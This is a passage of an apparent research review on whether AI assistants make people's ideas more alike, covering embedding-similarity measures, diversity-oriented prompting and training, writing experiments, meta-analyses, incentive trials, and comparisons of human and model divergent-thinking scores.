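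Patel and colleagues didn't control for text length, which can seriously distort similarity scores. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same online comments to different lengths and compared their embeddings. With one embedding model, the average similarity was 0.452 for the first ten words and 0.612 for the first 150. With another, it hardly changed. Liu and Shu list Patel and colleagues' study among those at risk of this error, but they did not recheck its data or test its embedding model.

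One-word answers avoid the problem and show a less uniform trend. Parikh found that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models had become more conventional over successive releases, while several recent Claude models had become less so. After separating small models from large ones, Parikh found no clear overall trend. The evidence that models are alike is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are becoming more alike.

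### Whether the likeness can be removed

The proposed division loses its main justification if developers can make assistants as varied as people. The easiest approach is to change the request. Using 15 models, Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings, such as asking the model to answer as a poet known for startling images. Every wording made the embeddings more spread out. With the poet wording, a measure of how many independent directions the embeddings vary in rose from 43.7 to 120.2.

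The variety of ideas rose much less. When a language model sorted the answers by their main idea, the variety was equivalent to 3.3 equally common ideas with the plain request and 4.0 with the poet wording, a difference that could be due to chance. The most common idea's share of the answers that the model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the model could classify fewer answers with the poet wording.

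Asking for something unusual can also lead to similar answers. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. A company that tells its assistant to avoid obvious products may get many versions of the same, less obvious product.

In verbalized sampling, a more systematic method, the user asks the model to write several possible answers with a probability for each, and can then draw from the whole list. Schaeffer and colleagues cite it among earlier prompting methods that raised measured diversity. In one experiment on product ideas, building variety into the prompts worked as well as human guidance.

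Another approach is to have the model answer as many different people. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) compared this approach with metaphors that 644 real writers wrote for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. About half the writers were native English speakers, and the others had 34 native languages among them. Some worked alone, some saw suggestions from GPT-4o first, and some wrote their own metaphor and got GPT-4o's help only with explaining it.

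The researchers measured how close each metaphor was to the average of the others in its group, so a higher number means less variety.

| Writers | Working alone | With AI ideas | With AI help on the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Other writers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Native and non-native speakers both lost variety when the AI supplied ideas, but lost little when it helped only with explanations. Independent readers rated the two groups' unaided metaphors about equally, so the non-native speakers' extra variety didn't come from worse writing.

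Dong and Yakura then had GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27b imitate each writer, using details such as age, education, native language and political views. Every simulated group was less varied than every human group, including the people who had seen AI ideas. Claude's simulation was the most varied, with about 75% of the diversity of the people working alone. Letting the simulated non-native speakers write in their own languages and then translate increased diversity, but Claude's score was still 0.528.

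Raising the temperature lowered the scores to about 0.50, where they leveled off. Only GPT-4o mini at temperature 2 scored lower, but about one in seven of its words was gibberish. This is the problem shown in the temperature table, where unsuitable words take the place of good ones. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that higher temperatures did not steadily bring models closer to the breadth of human answers.

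The simulation used one kind of short text, so its failure may not extend to other kinds. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) had more success with fiction. Adding an author's biography to each prompt reduced the average similarity by more than 0.1 in all three genres tested, and the AI texts within a genre became more varied on average than the human ones. They still didn't cover the same range of meanings as the human texts. A biography may give the model more material than a list of demographic details, or longer texts may allow more variation.

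Developers can also train for variety directly. Li, Zhang and colleagues designed a method called DARLING, which changes the reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a request, and a separate classifier decides which of them mean the same thing. Each answer then receives:

reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ from it

Suppose the model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the three other jokes, so it keeps two-thirds of its quality score. The other two jokes keep their full scores. Because the formula multiplies quality by difference, a strange but bad joke still gets a low score.

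The researchers compared DARLING with ordinary reinforcement learning on two Llama models. They counted how many different answers a model gave to the same request, and used GPT-4o to judge how often the model's answers beat those of a reference model.

| Model | Training | Different answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None added | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| | Ordinary | 2.08 | 48.7% |
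| | DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | None added | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| | Ordinary | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| | DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

DARLING improved quality more than ordinary training did, while keeping or increasing variety. For example, before this training, the larger model recommended Amazon all four times it was asked where to shop for a leather wallet. Afterward, it recommended Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, with different reasons each time.

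This is the strongest evidence that AI assistants give similar answers partly because of choices developers make in training. However, the models are old, and Li, Zhang and colleagues did not compare the variety of the models' answers with that of people's. They also measured variety within one model at a time. If several companies adopted the method, each assistant might suggest a wider range of products, but the ranges could still overlap.

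## What AI help does to the variety of people's ideas

The argument's third premise is that people who take ideas from AI produce more similar work. If an assistant suggests to everyone that they compare time to a river, their writing becomes more alike only if they keep the comparison. Testing this premise requires experiments in which some people use AI for a task and others do the same task without it.

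### Short stories with and without AI ideas

Much of the later research builds on an experiment with very short stories. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Of these, 95 worked alone, 100 could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea to start from, and the other 98 could ask for up to five. Using the AI was optional, and 88% of those with access used it at least once. Those who could ask for five ideas requested 2.55 on average.

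A separate group of 600 evaluators each read six stories, without knowing that some writers had had access to AI. They rated each story's novelty by how novel, original and rare it was. They also rated its usefulness, which Doshi and Hauser adapted for fiction to mean whether the story suited its audience and could become a published book.

| Rise in average rating | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
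|---|---|---|
| Novelty, all writers | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Usefulness, all writers | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| Novelty, less creative writers | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| Usefulness, less creative writers | 5.5% | 11.5% |

The percentages are relative to the ratings of comparable writers who worked alone. "Less creative" refers to scores on the Divergent Association Task, which everyone took before writing. High scorers wrote highly rated stories with or without AI, so nearly all the benefit went to low scorers. With up to five ideas available, low scorers caught up with high scorers. Evaluators found the AI-assisted stories more enjoyable and more likely to have a plot twist, but not funnier. Writers did not rate their own stories higher when they had access to AI.

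Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, found a similar leveling among 360 people, mostly students, who wrote about what they would create with their thoughts if they could. Scores on the Divergent Association Task helped predict the ratings of people who worked alone, but not of people who could use ChatGPT-4.2.

To see whether the stories had become more alike, Doshi and Hauser compared the embedding of each story with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. The cosine similarity, multiplied by 100, rose by 0.87 points among writers who could get one AI idea and by 0.72 points among those who could get five.

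The paper also expresses these rises as 10.7% and 8.9%, which are percentages of the gap between the least and most typical stories by people working alone. That gap was 8.10 points, so the 0.87-point rise with access to one AI idea is 10.7% of it. The percentages don't mean that the stories became about a tenth more alike. They also depend on only two stories, since one even less typical story would have widened the gap and made the same rise a smaller percentage.

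The AI ideas seem to have caused the rise in similarity. The stories of people with access to one idea were 5.2% more similar to GPT-4's suggestions than the stories of people working alone. (This percentage has a different base, which is the average similarity between an unaided story and a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic.) Choosing among five ideas did little to restore variety. One likely explanation is that the five ideas resembled those GPT-4 gave everyone else.

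If that explanation is right, people who get more varied suggestions should write more varied stories. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* (2026) tested this by having AI write 300 story plots as ten different personas. Writers with access to these plots produced stories about as varied as those written without AI, and there were some signs that seeing a single plot increased variety. Personas were less successful in Dong and Yakura's experiment with metaphors, but there the AI wrote everything itself, whereas here people wrote their own stories from the AI's plots.

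Other researchers have found the same loss in brainstorming. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) found that different people's ideas were closer in meaning when they used ChatGPT. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*, reanalyzed earlier experiments in which ChatGPT had made individual ideas more creative, and found that it had also made the ideas less varied as a set.

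### How large the loss is on average

A rise of 0.87 points in one experiment is hard to compare with results from experiments that measured similarity differently. Meta-analyses solve this by dividing each study's difference between two groups by the standard deviation of the scores, then averaging the results across studies. An effect of 1 therefore means the groups differ by one standard deviation.

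*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) is the largest meta-analysis of variety so far. It combines 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people using AI with people working without it, using a model that allows for related results within a study. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.334.

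Researchers usually call an effect of this size small. If similarity scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the typical AI-assisted text is more similar to the other texts in its group than 63% of unaided texts are to the others in theirs. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a much larger loss. It estimated the effect of AI help on variety at −0.86, which would raise the 63% to about 81%. But this average comes from only six effect sizes in four studies, and two of the six are from Doshi and Hauser's experiment. Another of the studies compared human stories with stories that 60 language models wrote on their own, which is poor evidence about people who write with AI help. Leaving out the most extreme result reduced the estimate to −0.66.

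The six results also differed greatly, and Holzner and colleagues attribute 94% of the variation to real differences between the experiments rather than to chance. They estimate that the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.56 across experiments. If it is normally distributed around a mean of −0.86, AI help would increase variety in about 6% of similar experiments. Six results are too few to measure this spread well, but they are enough to show that AI's effect on variety depends on the experiment.

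Publication bias could exaggerate any of these averages, because journals may prefer experiments that find a loss of variety to those that find nothing. De Rooij and Biskjaer conclude that such bias does not explain their result. Holzner and colleagues had too few studies of variety to run the usual tests for it. De Rooij and Biskjaer's newer estimate is better because it uses far more evidence and has passed a check for this bias.

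The same literature generally confirms the benefit to individuals. Holzner and colleagues estimate that AI help raises individual creativity by 0.27 standard deviations, with no sign of publication bias. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, which covers 44 studies, puts the gain at 0.54 but finds signs of possible bias. The loss of variety can't be subtracted from this gain, because it is measured in standard deviations of similarity rather than rated creativity, and these studies don't show how much variety a given gain in creativity is worth.

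De Rooij and Biskjaer found that AI help reduced the variety of ideas most when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transportation. The loss was smaller in looser exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. According to Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, the two researchers suspect that people rely more on AI's predictable suggestions when the problem is specific. A request for a new product is much closer to the transportation problem than to the paperclip exercise, so the kitchen goods company is likely to see the larger loss.

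Psychologists already knew that seeing an example makes it harder to think of something different, an effect they call fixation. De Rooij and Biskjaer told Dolan that their results look like fixation on a larger scale, because so many people now see similar examples at the same time. They also found a small loss of variety outside the laboratory, in studies of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. There is tentative evidence that some of this loss remains when people later work without AI.

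People seem to add some variety of their own to the ideas they take from AI. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* used data from several earlier studies to compare people's ideas with ideas that GPT-3 and GPT-4 produced by themselves. The AI ideas were more similar to one another in every comparison, with effect sizes from 0.38 to 5.54. Even the smallest of these is larger than de Rooij and Biskjaer's average for people who use AI. The tasks and measures differ, so this is only rough evidence.

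### A human partner as the comparison

Most of these experiments compare people working with AI to people working alone, so it is hard to know what the AI itself contributes. Someone who brainstorms with a colleague also hears ideas they would not have had alone, and may also get stuck on the colleague's first suggestion. If people list more uses for a brick with AI, or their ideas become more alike, working with any partner might have had the same effect.

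Clin Lai, Roger Beaty and two colleagues therefore gave the people in their comparison group a human partner. Lai told McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, that they did this because AI contributes a great deal of language to the search for ideas, as another person would, while someone working alone gets no such input. The researchers compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with an AI chatbot. *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, the study's preprint, reports that they assigned partners at random and registered their plan in advance. Everyone did the Alternate Uses Task and wrote a story, taking turns with their partner.

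People working with AI listed about 12 uses for each object and human pairs listed about 10, but the human pairs' uses differed more from one another. The chatbot's own ideas were alike, which partly explains the difference, but people's own ideas were also more varied with a human partner than with AI. The difference grew during the session, as human pairs moved further from their earlier ideas than people with AI did.

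The AI-assisted ideas also looked more original, but the chatbot's advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. The chatbot took about 13 words to describe a use, while people took about 3. Liu and Shu's warning that text length can distort similarity scores applies here too. The result for people's own contributions is less vulnerable to this problem because it excludes the chatbot's long answers.

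People in human pairs also heard suggestions throughout the task, so hearing suggestions does not in itself seem to make ideas more alike. The 68 pairs brought together 136 people with different experiences, whereas the other 72 people all had the same AI partner. Beaty favors this kind of explanation, saying that people draw on idiosyncratic experiences while a model has learned to be predictable. Lai suggests that people may instead have made less effort when they worked with AI. The study's data can't distinguish between these explanations, but the experiment with ten personas supports the first, since varied AI suggestions preserved variety there.

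A human partner is a fairer comparison for finding out what is special about AI, but it doesn't suit every decision. A pair's ten uses come to five per person, while the person with AI ended up with twelve. A company considering an AI subscription for an employee who now works alone needs to know how working with AI differs from working alone. Lai and Beaty's result matters more to a company that would let AI replace meetings between colleagues.

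### Paying people to be original

The main objection to this evidence is that participants had little reason to come up with different ideas. Doshi and Hauser did not pay more for better or more unusual stories, and someone who earns the same for any eight sentences may just tidy up the first suggestion and submit it. Many experiments also limited the AI to one task, such as supplying an idea at the start, so participants could not challenge its suggestions or ask for another version.

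Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, designed two randomized trials to answer this objection. In the first, 200 people wrote a story of 250 to 350 words. In the second, 400 people wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera, using a list of its features. In each trial, half the participants had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini next to their text. They had to send it at least one message but could ask for anything and use as much or as little of the answer as they wanted.

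The researchers also varied what they promised to reward. They asked some people to imagine competing with many others for a bonus that would go only to the most original entries. They told the others that anyone whose text scored well enough on a guide covering qualities such as organization, grammar and accuracy would get a bonus. Everyone got the same small bonus, but they learned this only after they had finished writing, so the promise could still influence what they wrote.

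Most people who could use AI began by asking it for a complete draft; 91% requested at least one full story and 83% at least one full pitch. These first drafts were very similar, and many of the stories opened with the narrator waking up somewhere. But people seldom submitted a draft unchanged. They edited it, asked for changes or wrote their own text instead, and the texts became steadily less similar as the session went on.

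Jo and Raghavan measured how much variety people recovered in this way. They first calculated how similar the AI's first drafts were to one another, and subtracted the similarity between texts by people who had the same promised reward but no AI. They then did the same for the final texts. Dividing the second number by the first gives the share of the extra similarity that remained. They used seven embedding models, and these are the results for one of them, all-MiniLM-L12:

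| Text and promised reward | Extra similarity, first AI drafts | Extra similarity, final texts | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story, for quality | 0.196 | 0.062 | 32% |
| Story, for originality | 0.221 | 0.043 | 20% |
| Pitch, for quality | 0.173 | 0.117 | 68% |
| Pitch, for originality | 0.157 | 0.030 | 19% |

Editing alone removed about two-thirds of the extra similarity between stories, even when people were aiming for quality. For pitches, it removed only about a third. Pitches are short and everyone was describing the same camera, so people had less room to differ without deliberate effort.

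The promise of a reward for originality reduced the extra similarity of the final pitches from 0.117 to 0.030, a fall of 74%, with a margin of error of 35 percentage points. On six of the seven embedding models, AI-assisted pitches were significantly more varied when people were trying to be original. The stories were also more varied on most models, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The first trial had only 50 people in each group, and its task already left plenty of room for variety.

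People did not recover all the lost variety. Across both trials and both rewards, the final AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike than the unaided ones in 19 of 28 tests. For pitches by people who were trying to be original, the difference was significant on four of the seven embedding models. The final AI-assisted stories were no longer more alike than the unaided ones on measures based on shared words, but they still were on most of the embedding models. People had apparently replaced the AI's phrases more thoroughly than its style or its way of telling a story.

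### How people recovered the variety

People who wanted to be original still used AI but copied less from it. For each final text, Jo and Raghavan calculated the share of short word sequences that had first appeared in one of the AI's answers rather than in the person's own message. In the median pitch, this share was 87% when people aimed for quality and 67% when they aimed for originality.

The half of the story writers who copied least from the AI wrote stories about as varied as those of people without AI. Some had tried the AI and found its drafts disappointing, and one ignored it almost completely because "I felt it was too easy." These writers chose how much to copy and may already have been more independent, so the comparison doesn't prove that copying less would make everyone else's stories as varied. Still, in both trials most of the recovered variety seems to have come from people's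 own editing. People who aimed for originality in their stories spent up to 50% more time writing instructions to the AI, without a matching gain in variety.

Experienced AI users showed no sign of having better strategies for being original. Story writers who copied more rated their familiarity with AI for writing at 1.84 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.26 for those who copied less. If this pattern holds more widely, the loss of variety could grow as people get used to the tools.

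GPT-6 Luna, used as an LLM judge, gave somewhat lower marks for technical quality to the texts of people who had tried to be original. When Jo and Raghavan compared only pitches with the same score, those written for originality were still more varied at every score from 5 to 8 out of 8, so lower quality does not explain the extra variety.

The AI had less influence over what people wrote about in these trials than in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, where it supplied the story idea, and this may have made the loss of variety smaller. Story writers planned their characters and plot for up to five minutes before they had access to AI, and the researchers gave the pitch writers the product's features. Even so, AI-assisted stories were more alike, which suggests that AI can reduce variety through the writing as well as the idea.

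### Markets that reward difference

Jo and Raghavan's results suggest that experiments with flat pay overstate the loss of variety in markets where customers compare many offers and pay more for an unusual one. An advertising agency that submits the same slogan as its rivals will probably lose the contract, so it has a reason to throw away the AI's first draft. Such a market also weakens the social dilemma among writers. People whose manager grades each text separately against a checklist are more like the pitch writers who aimed for quality, whose pitches kept two-thirds of the extra similarity.

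To encourage variety, a prize has to reward people for being different, and rewarding good work may not be enough. Atzori and colleagues paid some writers according to how creative evaluators found their text. Others competed in tournaments of four, in which only the writer with the highest score was paid, at four times the rate. A third group entered a lottery whose outcome did not depend on what they wrote. The pay scheme had little effect on rated creativity or on how people used ChatGPT. This doesn't contradict Jo and Raghavan, because evaluators scored each text on its own merits, so a writer could win with an idea that many others had also used. Atzori and colleagues did not measure variety, so their experiment does not show whether the tournament affected it.

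The kitchen goods company could copy the trials by promising a bonus for good ideas that few other employees have. It can see all hundred ideas and count how many are for lunchboxes. Other organizations would need a way to compare each submission with the rest.

University applicants have strong reasons to stand out and much more at stake than a bonus of a dollar or two. Jo and Raghavan mention admissions as a setting where competition might counteract the effect of AI. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* analyzed 372,793 personal statements submitted to four American universities before and after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The later essays used a wider range of words, but their ideas were less varied and their themes less distinctive.

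Other changes in those years, such as new essay questions or different applicants, could have contributed to the shift. But if AI is the main cause, even strong competition did not preserve variety here. Applicants can't see the essays they are competing with, so they can replace wording that sounds like AI, as the story writers in the trials did, without knowing that thousands of others have chosen the same theme.

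## Whether people are better than AI at divergent thinking

The argument's fourth premise is that the variety lost when people use AI is useful. The loss matters only if the ideas they would otherwise have had were worth having. Whether people or AI score higher on average is a different question from whose ideas add more to a shared pool, though the two are easy to confuse.

### Who scores higher on average

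The largest comparison of average scores uses the Divergent Association Task, the test that asks for ten unrelated words. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared lists from 100,000 volunteers in five English-speaking countries with 500 lists from each of several models. OpenAI's GPT-4 beat the human average, and Google's GeminiPro roughly matched it. GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4, did worse than the original. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.5 increased its average to 85.6, higher than 72% of the people's scores.

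The researchers also tested a wider set of models, released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several scored higher than the average person, but none reached the average score of the top half of people.

This doesn't mean that half of all people beat every model, because the researchers chose the top half using the same scores that they then averaged. The top half of any varied set of scores has a higher average than the whole set. A like-for-like comparison would use the average for all people and the average for all of a model's lists, such as GPT-4's 500, or the average for the top half of each. If people's scores follow a normal distribution, the top half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the overall mean, and about 21% of people score higher than that. GPT-4 could therefore outscore 72% of people and still score below the top half's average.

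Some people also reach the top half through luck and would score lower on a second attempt. To show that creative people outperform AI, researchers would have to identify them with one test and compare them with AI on another.

Dawei Wang and Haipeng Shen of the University of Hong Kong gave the same task to 9,198 people on several continents and collected 215,542 responses from AI models. People and models both averaged about 79, according to HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026). People's scores ranged from about 35 to 95, while the models' ranged only from 70 to 85. Domanti and colleagues found a similar pattern on the Alternate Uses Task, where ChatGPT-4o's scores clustered around the average for 81 students, with none very low or very high.

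Human scores range from 35 points below the models' lowest score to only 10 points above their highest, so much of the extra spread comes from poor lists.

A model's score depends partly on the request. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues asked models for either any ten words or ten different ones, and every model tested both ways scored lower when asked for any ten. Shen considers the equal averages natural because models learn from human text, but that learning doesn't fix a model's score at the human average.

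The result also depends on which people take the test. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) reports a human average of 75.3 among 102 paid online participants. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 80.9 among 26,585 people from 159 countries. Zhuo and colleagues scored all ten words instead of the usual seven, so the two averages are not exactly comparable. Still, a model that averages 79 could beat one group and lose to another.

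### Tests of models from 2026

Many of the models in these comparisons are now old. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 60 models, including newer ones. GPT-5.4 had the highest score on the Divergent Association Task, and the models averaged 81.1, compared with 78.4 for people.

A simple program that picks words one at a time to maximize the distance between their embeddings scored 94.1, higher than both averages. The program has no ideas, so a high score alone is weak evidence that a machine is creative. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) makes a similar objection and proposes a version of the task in which every word must also relate to a given word. For "rock", a good list might include "guitar", "cliff" and "cradle".

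Divergent thinking tests are only a rough guide to creativity, even among people. Schapiro and colleagues cite studies in which scores on the Alternate Uses Task correlated at about 0.2 with people's own reports of their creative achievements. The tests also don't measure the kind of originality that AI has shown by producing new results in mathematics.

Larger models may not do much better on these tests. Zhuo and colleagues gave the word task to 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scores rose with the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but the gains shrank as models grew. The fitted curve peaks at roughly 95 billion parameters, about a tenth of the size they assumed for those two models. But they had to guess the sizes of commercial models, and this type of curve always turns down somewhere, so their data are better evidence that the gains level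 off than that the largest models do worse.

*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of creative work, including stories, humor, metaphors and scientific ideas. It evaluated 83 models released between 2024 and 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. On the five tasks with human answers, the top person still beat the top model, although the best models came close. This comparison is even more selective than one with the top half of people, since the best person in a large sample is bound to be exceptional.

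*Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026), a review of research up to June 2026, also found that models beat the average person in most independent comparisons of divergent thinking, by about 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. Part of this advantage depends on how many ideas the models list. The best people still outperformed the models in large samples.

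An employee chosen at random will therefore probably score lower than a recent model on a short test of divergent thinking, although a company may have a few who score higher. Their lead may not last, because developers have released stronger models since these tests, and *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) reports that AI systems made up of several agents already beat groups of people.

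### Whose ideas add more to a shared pool

GPT-5.4 got the highest score in Schapiro and colleagues' test, yet it included the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' data, more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists included "ocean", while people's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists. Wang and Shen drew 1,000 words at random from people's responses and 1,000 from AI's. The human sample contained 577 different words and the AI sample contained 181.

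Schapiro and colleagues also found that none of the tests they examined, including the Divergent Association Task, significantly predicted how varied a model's answers to ordinary open-ended requests would be. A developer could therefore improve a model's score on these tests without making its users' ideas less alike.

Wenger and Kenett measured originality and variety in the same experiment. They gave 22 models and their 102 participants three tests: the Alternate Uses Task, the Divergent Association Task and Forward Flow. Forward Flow measures how far people's thoughts move from one another. People start with a given word and keep writing the next word that comes to mind, up to 20 words.

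To measure variety, the researchers joined each participant's answers to a question into one text and computed the semantic distance between texts from different participants. They used only seven models for this part, each from a different company, so that closely related models, such as two versions of Llama, wouldn't make AI look more uniform than it is.

| Test | Originality, people | Originality, models | Variety, people | Variety, models |
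|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | 0.696 | 0.711 | 0.738 | 0.459 |
| Divergent Association Task | 0.753 | 0.801 | 0.819 | 0.665 |
| Forward Flow | 0.637 | 0.603 | 0.835 | 0.534 |

The models were slightly more original than people on the Alternate Uses Task and clearly more original on the word list, and people did better on Forward Flow. But people's answers were far more varied on all three tests. The smallest gap in variety was 1.4 standard deviations, almost twice the largest gap in originality.

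Text length could have distorted these results, so the researchers changed the instructions until the models' answers were about as long as people's. They also repeated the comparison using only one-word answers. Variety rose to 0.708 for the models and 0.850 for people, so the gap shrank but remained large.

Asking the models to be more creative raised both originality and variety, but variety stayed below the human level. The strongest instruction asked for bold, original answers and promised $200 for the highest score. With it, originality on the Alternate Uses Task rose from 0.711 to 0.754, well above the human average, while variety rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure. Even telling the models to be bland and unoriginal raised variety slightly, to 0.492.

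Using models from different companies added little variety. In a test with more objects, five Llama models had an average variety of 0.441, compared with 0.445 for unrelated models. By this measure, a company that gave each department a different assistant would have gained almost no variety. The models tested were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, but Patel and colleagues found no recovery of variety on the Alternate Uses Task among models released up to July 2026.

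People therefore add more variety, even when AI gets better scores. This would still be worth little if the additional human ideas were bad.

### Whether the ideas AI misses are good

Moon and colleagues tested this possibility directly by looking for human ideas in what they call AI's semantic blind spots, where AI gives few answers. Their measure, EDGE (Expansion of Divergent Generative Expression), combines two scores to measure how far an idea falls outside the familiar clusters.

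One score measures isolation, which is high for breaking up a brick to make dye. The other measures ambiguity. A second clustering method gives each idea a membership between 0 and 1 in every cluster, and ambiguity is one minus the highest membership. To use invented numbers, building a wall might have a membership of 0.95 in the construction cluster, and so an ambiguity of 0.05. Stacking bricks for a game of "extreme Jenga" might belong partly with construction and partly with other uses, with a highest membership of 0.5 and so an ambiguity of 0.5. The researchers computed both scores with three embedding models, put the six results on a common scale and averaged them.

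They applied EDGE to three kinds of writing:

- Personal essays by students who enrolled at three American colleges, all from application years before ChatGPT became available
- Alternative uses for a brick and a knife, from 241 people
- Advice from 1,018 undergraduates to Becky, a student whose friend and roommate is stealing food from the pizzeria where they both work

GPT-5-mini answered the same questions. The researchers repeatedly mixed 120 human answers with 120 AI answers and calculated EDGE within the combined pool. (For the brick and knife, a person's whole list counted as one answer.) On average, people scored higher than the AI by 0.99 standard deviations of the individual scores for essays, 1.30 for alternative uses and 1.14 for advice. People's answers therefore fell outside the common clusters much more often.

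Long AI answers can't explain the whole human lead on alternative uses. GPT-5-mini took about 11 words to describe a use for a brick, while people took about 4. But Moon and colleagues also compared people's uses for a brick with lists from 66 models by 12 providers. Those models used fewer than two words per use, and the human lead was even larger, at 1.51 units.

An idea that many people share can look ordinary in a pool of human and AI answers even if AI never suggests it. The researchers therefore added one human answer at a time to a set of AI answers and recalculated that answer's EDGE score. A high score now meant that the AI rarely gave anything similar. To find out whether these unusual ideas were good, the researchers then compared the results of people with high-scoring answers to those of other people.

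The table shows β, the link between this score and each result. A β of 0.33 means that an essay one standard deviation further from the AI's ideas tended to be rated 0.33 standard deviations more creative.

| Human answers and how they were assessed | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Essays, creativity | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.35 |
| Essays, author's SAT score | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Essays, author's college grades | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
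| Advice, originality (human raters) | 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.26 |
| Advice, quality (human raters) | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.08 |
| Alternative uses, originality (human raters) | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| Alternative uses, originality (automatic) | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.10 |

Two automatic scores for the advice gave results similar to the human ratings. The researchers decided in advance to treat a β of −0.10 as the smallest meaningful disadvantage, and all nine intervals were above it. By this standard, the ideas that AI rarely produced were not meaningfully worse than other human ideas, and some were better.

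The links for alternative uses were close to zero when GPT-5-mini was the comparison. Against the 66 models, they rose to 0.17 with human raters and 0.16 with the automatic scorer. The intervals overlap, so the increase could be due to chance, but the result shows that the finding isn't limited to one model.

Unusual AI ideas did not have the same advantage. In the mixed pools, the link between EDGE and automatic creativity scores was 0.67 for human essays but only 0.05 for AI essays. For alternative uses, it was 0.45 for people and −0.11 for AI. Keeping only the AI's most unusual ideas would therefore not necessarily yield more creative ones.

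Working with AI did not remove the blind spots either. People who listed uses for a fork with GPT-4's help scored 0.39 units lower on EDGE than people who worked alone. When people worked alone, the ideas that the assisted group rarely had were about as original as their other ideas (β = 0.14, with an interval that just included zero).

### Why this doesn't show that human ideas beat AI's

All the links in the table compare human answers with one another. Suppose AI ideas average 4 out of 5, common human ideas average 3, and unusual human ideas average 3.1. Moon and colleagues would correctly find that unusual human ideas are at least as good as other human ideas, but the AI's ideas would still be much better on average. Human raters scored only the human answers in this study. Automatic scorers rated both human and AI answers, but the researchers used those ratings to see how creativity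 changed with EDGE, not to test whose ideas were better.

The meaning of "good" also varies between the tasks. For alternative uses, the raters judged only originality, so a use could score well even if it didn't work. It is also less surprising for unusual ideas to seem original than to be useful. The ratings of the advice to Becky are more informative because they cover quality as well as originality. Advice from people that the AI rarely gave was more original than people's other advice and about equal in quality.

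A version of GPT-4.1-mini, trained to imitate the ratings of 22 creativity researchers, scored the essays for creativity. On essays it had not seen in training, its scores correlated at 0.82 with the experts' average ratings. The agreement is good, but the strongest link the study found still depends on AI ratings of creativity.

The correlations with SAT scores and grades are small. A β of 0.10 corresponds to about 1% of the variation in SAT scores, and a β of 0.05 to about 0.25% of the variation in grades. Students who read widely might write less predictable essays and also do better in college, without one causing the other. The sample includes only students who were admitted and enrolled. Some with weak scores may have been admitted because their essays were exceptional, which would make any positive correlation weaker in this sample than among all applicants.

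Human ideas can be useful even if they are worse than AI ideas on average. In the earlier example, adding one uncorrelated human idea to a pool of similar AI ideas could help more than adding another AI idea. But that advantage depends on human ideas succeeding when the AI's ideas fail. EDGE measures how ideas differ in meaning, which is only indirect evidence about whether they succeed or fail together.

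A more direct test would have judges rate human and AI ideas for the same problem without knowing their source, then count how many of the best ideas came from each. It would also need to give the AI a fair chance to produce the human ideas it seemed to miss. Each of the 66 models gave only one list of ten uses for a brick, in response to a plain request. Some of the missing ideas might have appeared if the researchers had asked each model a hundred times, or had asked it to answer in the role of many different people.

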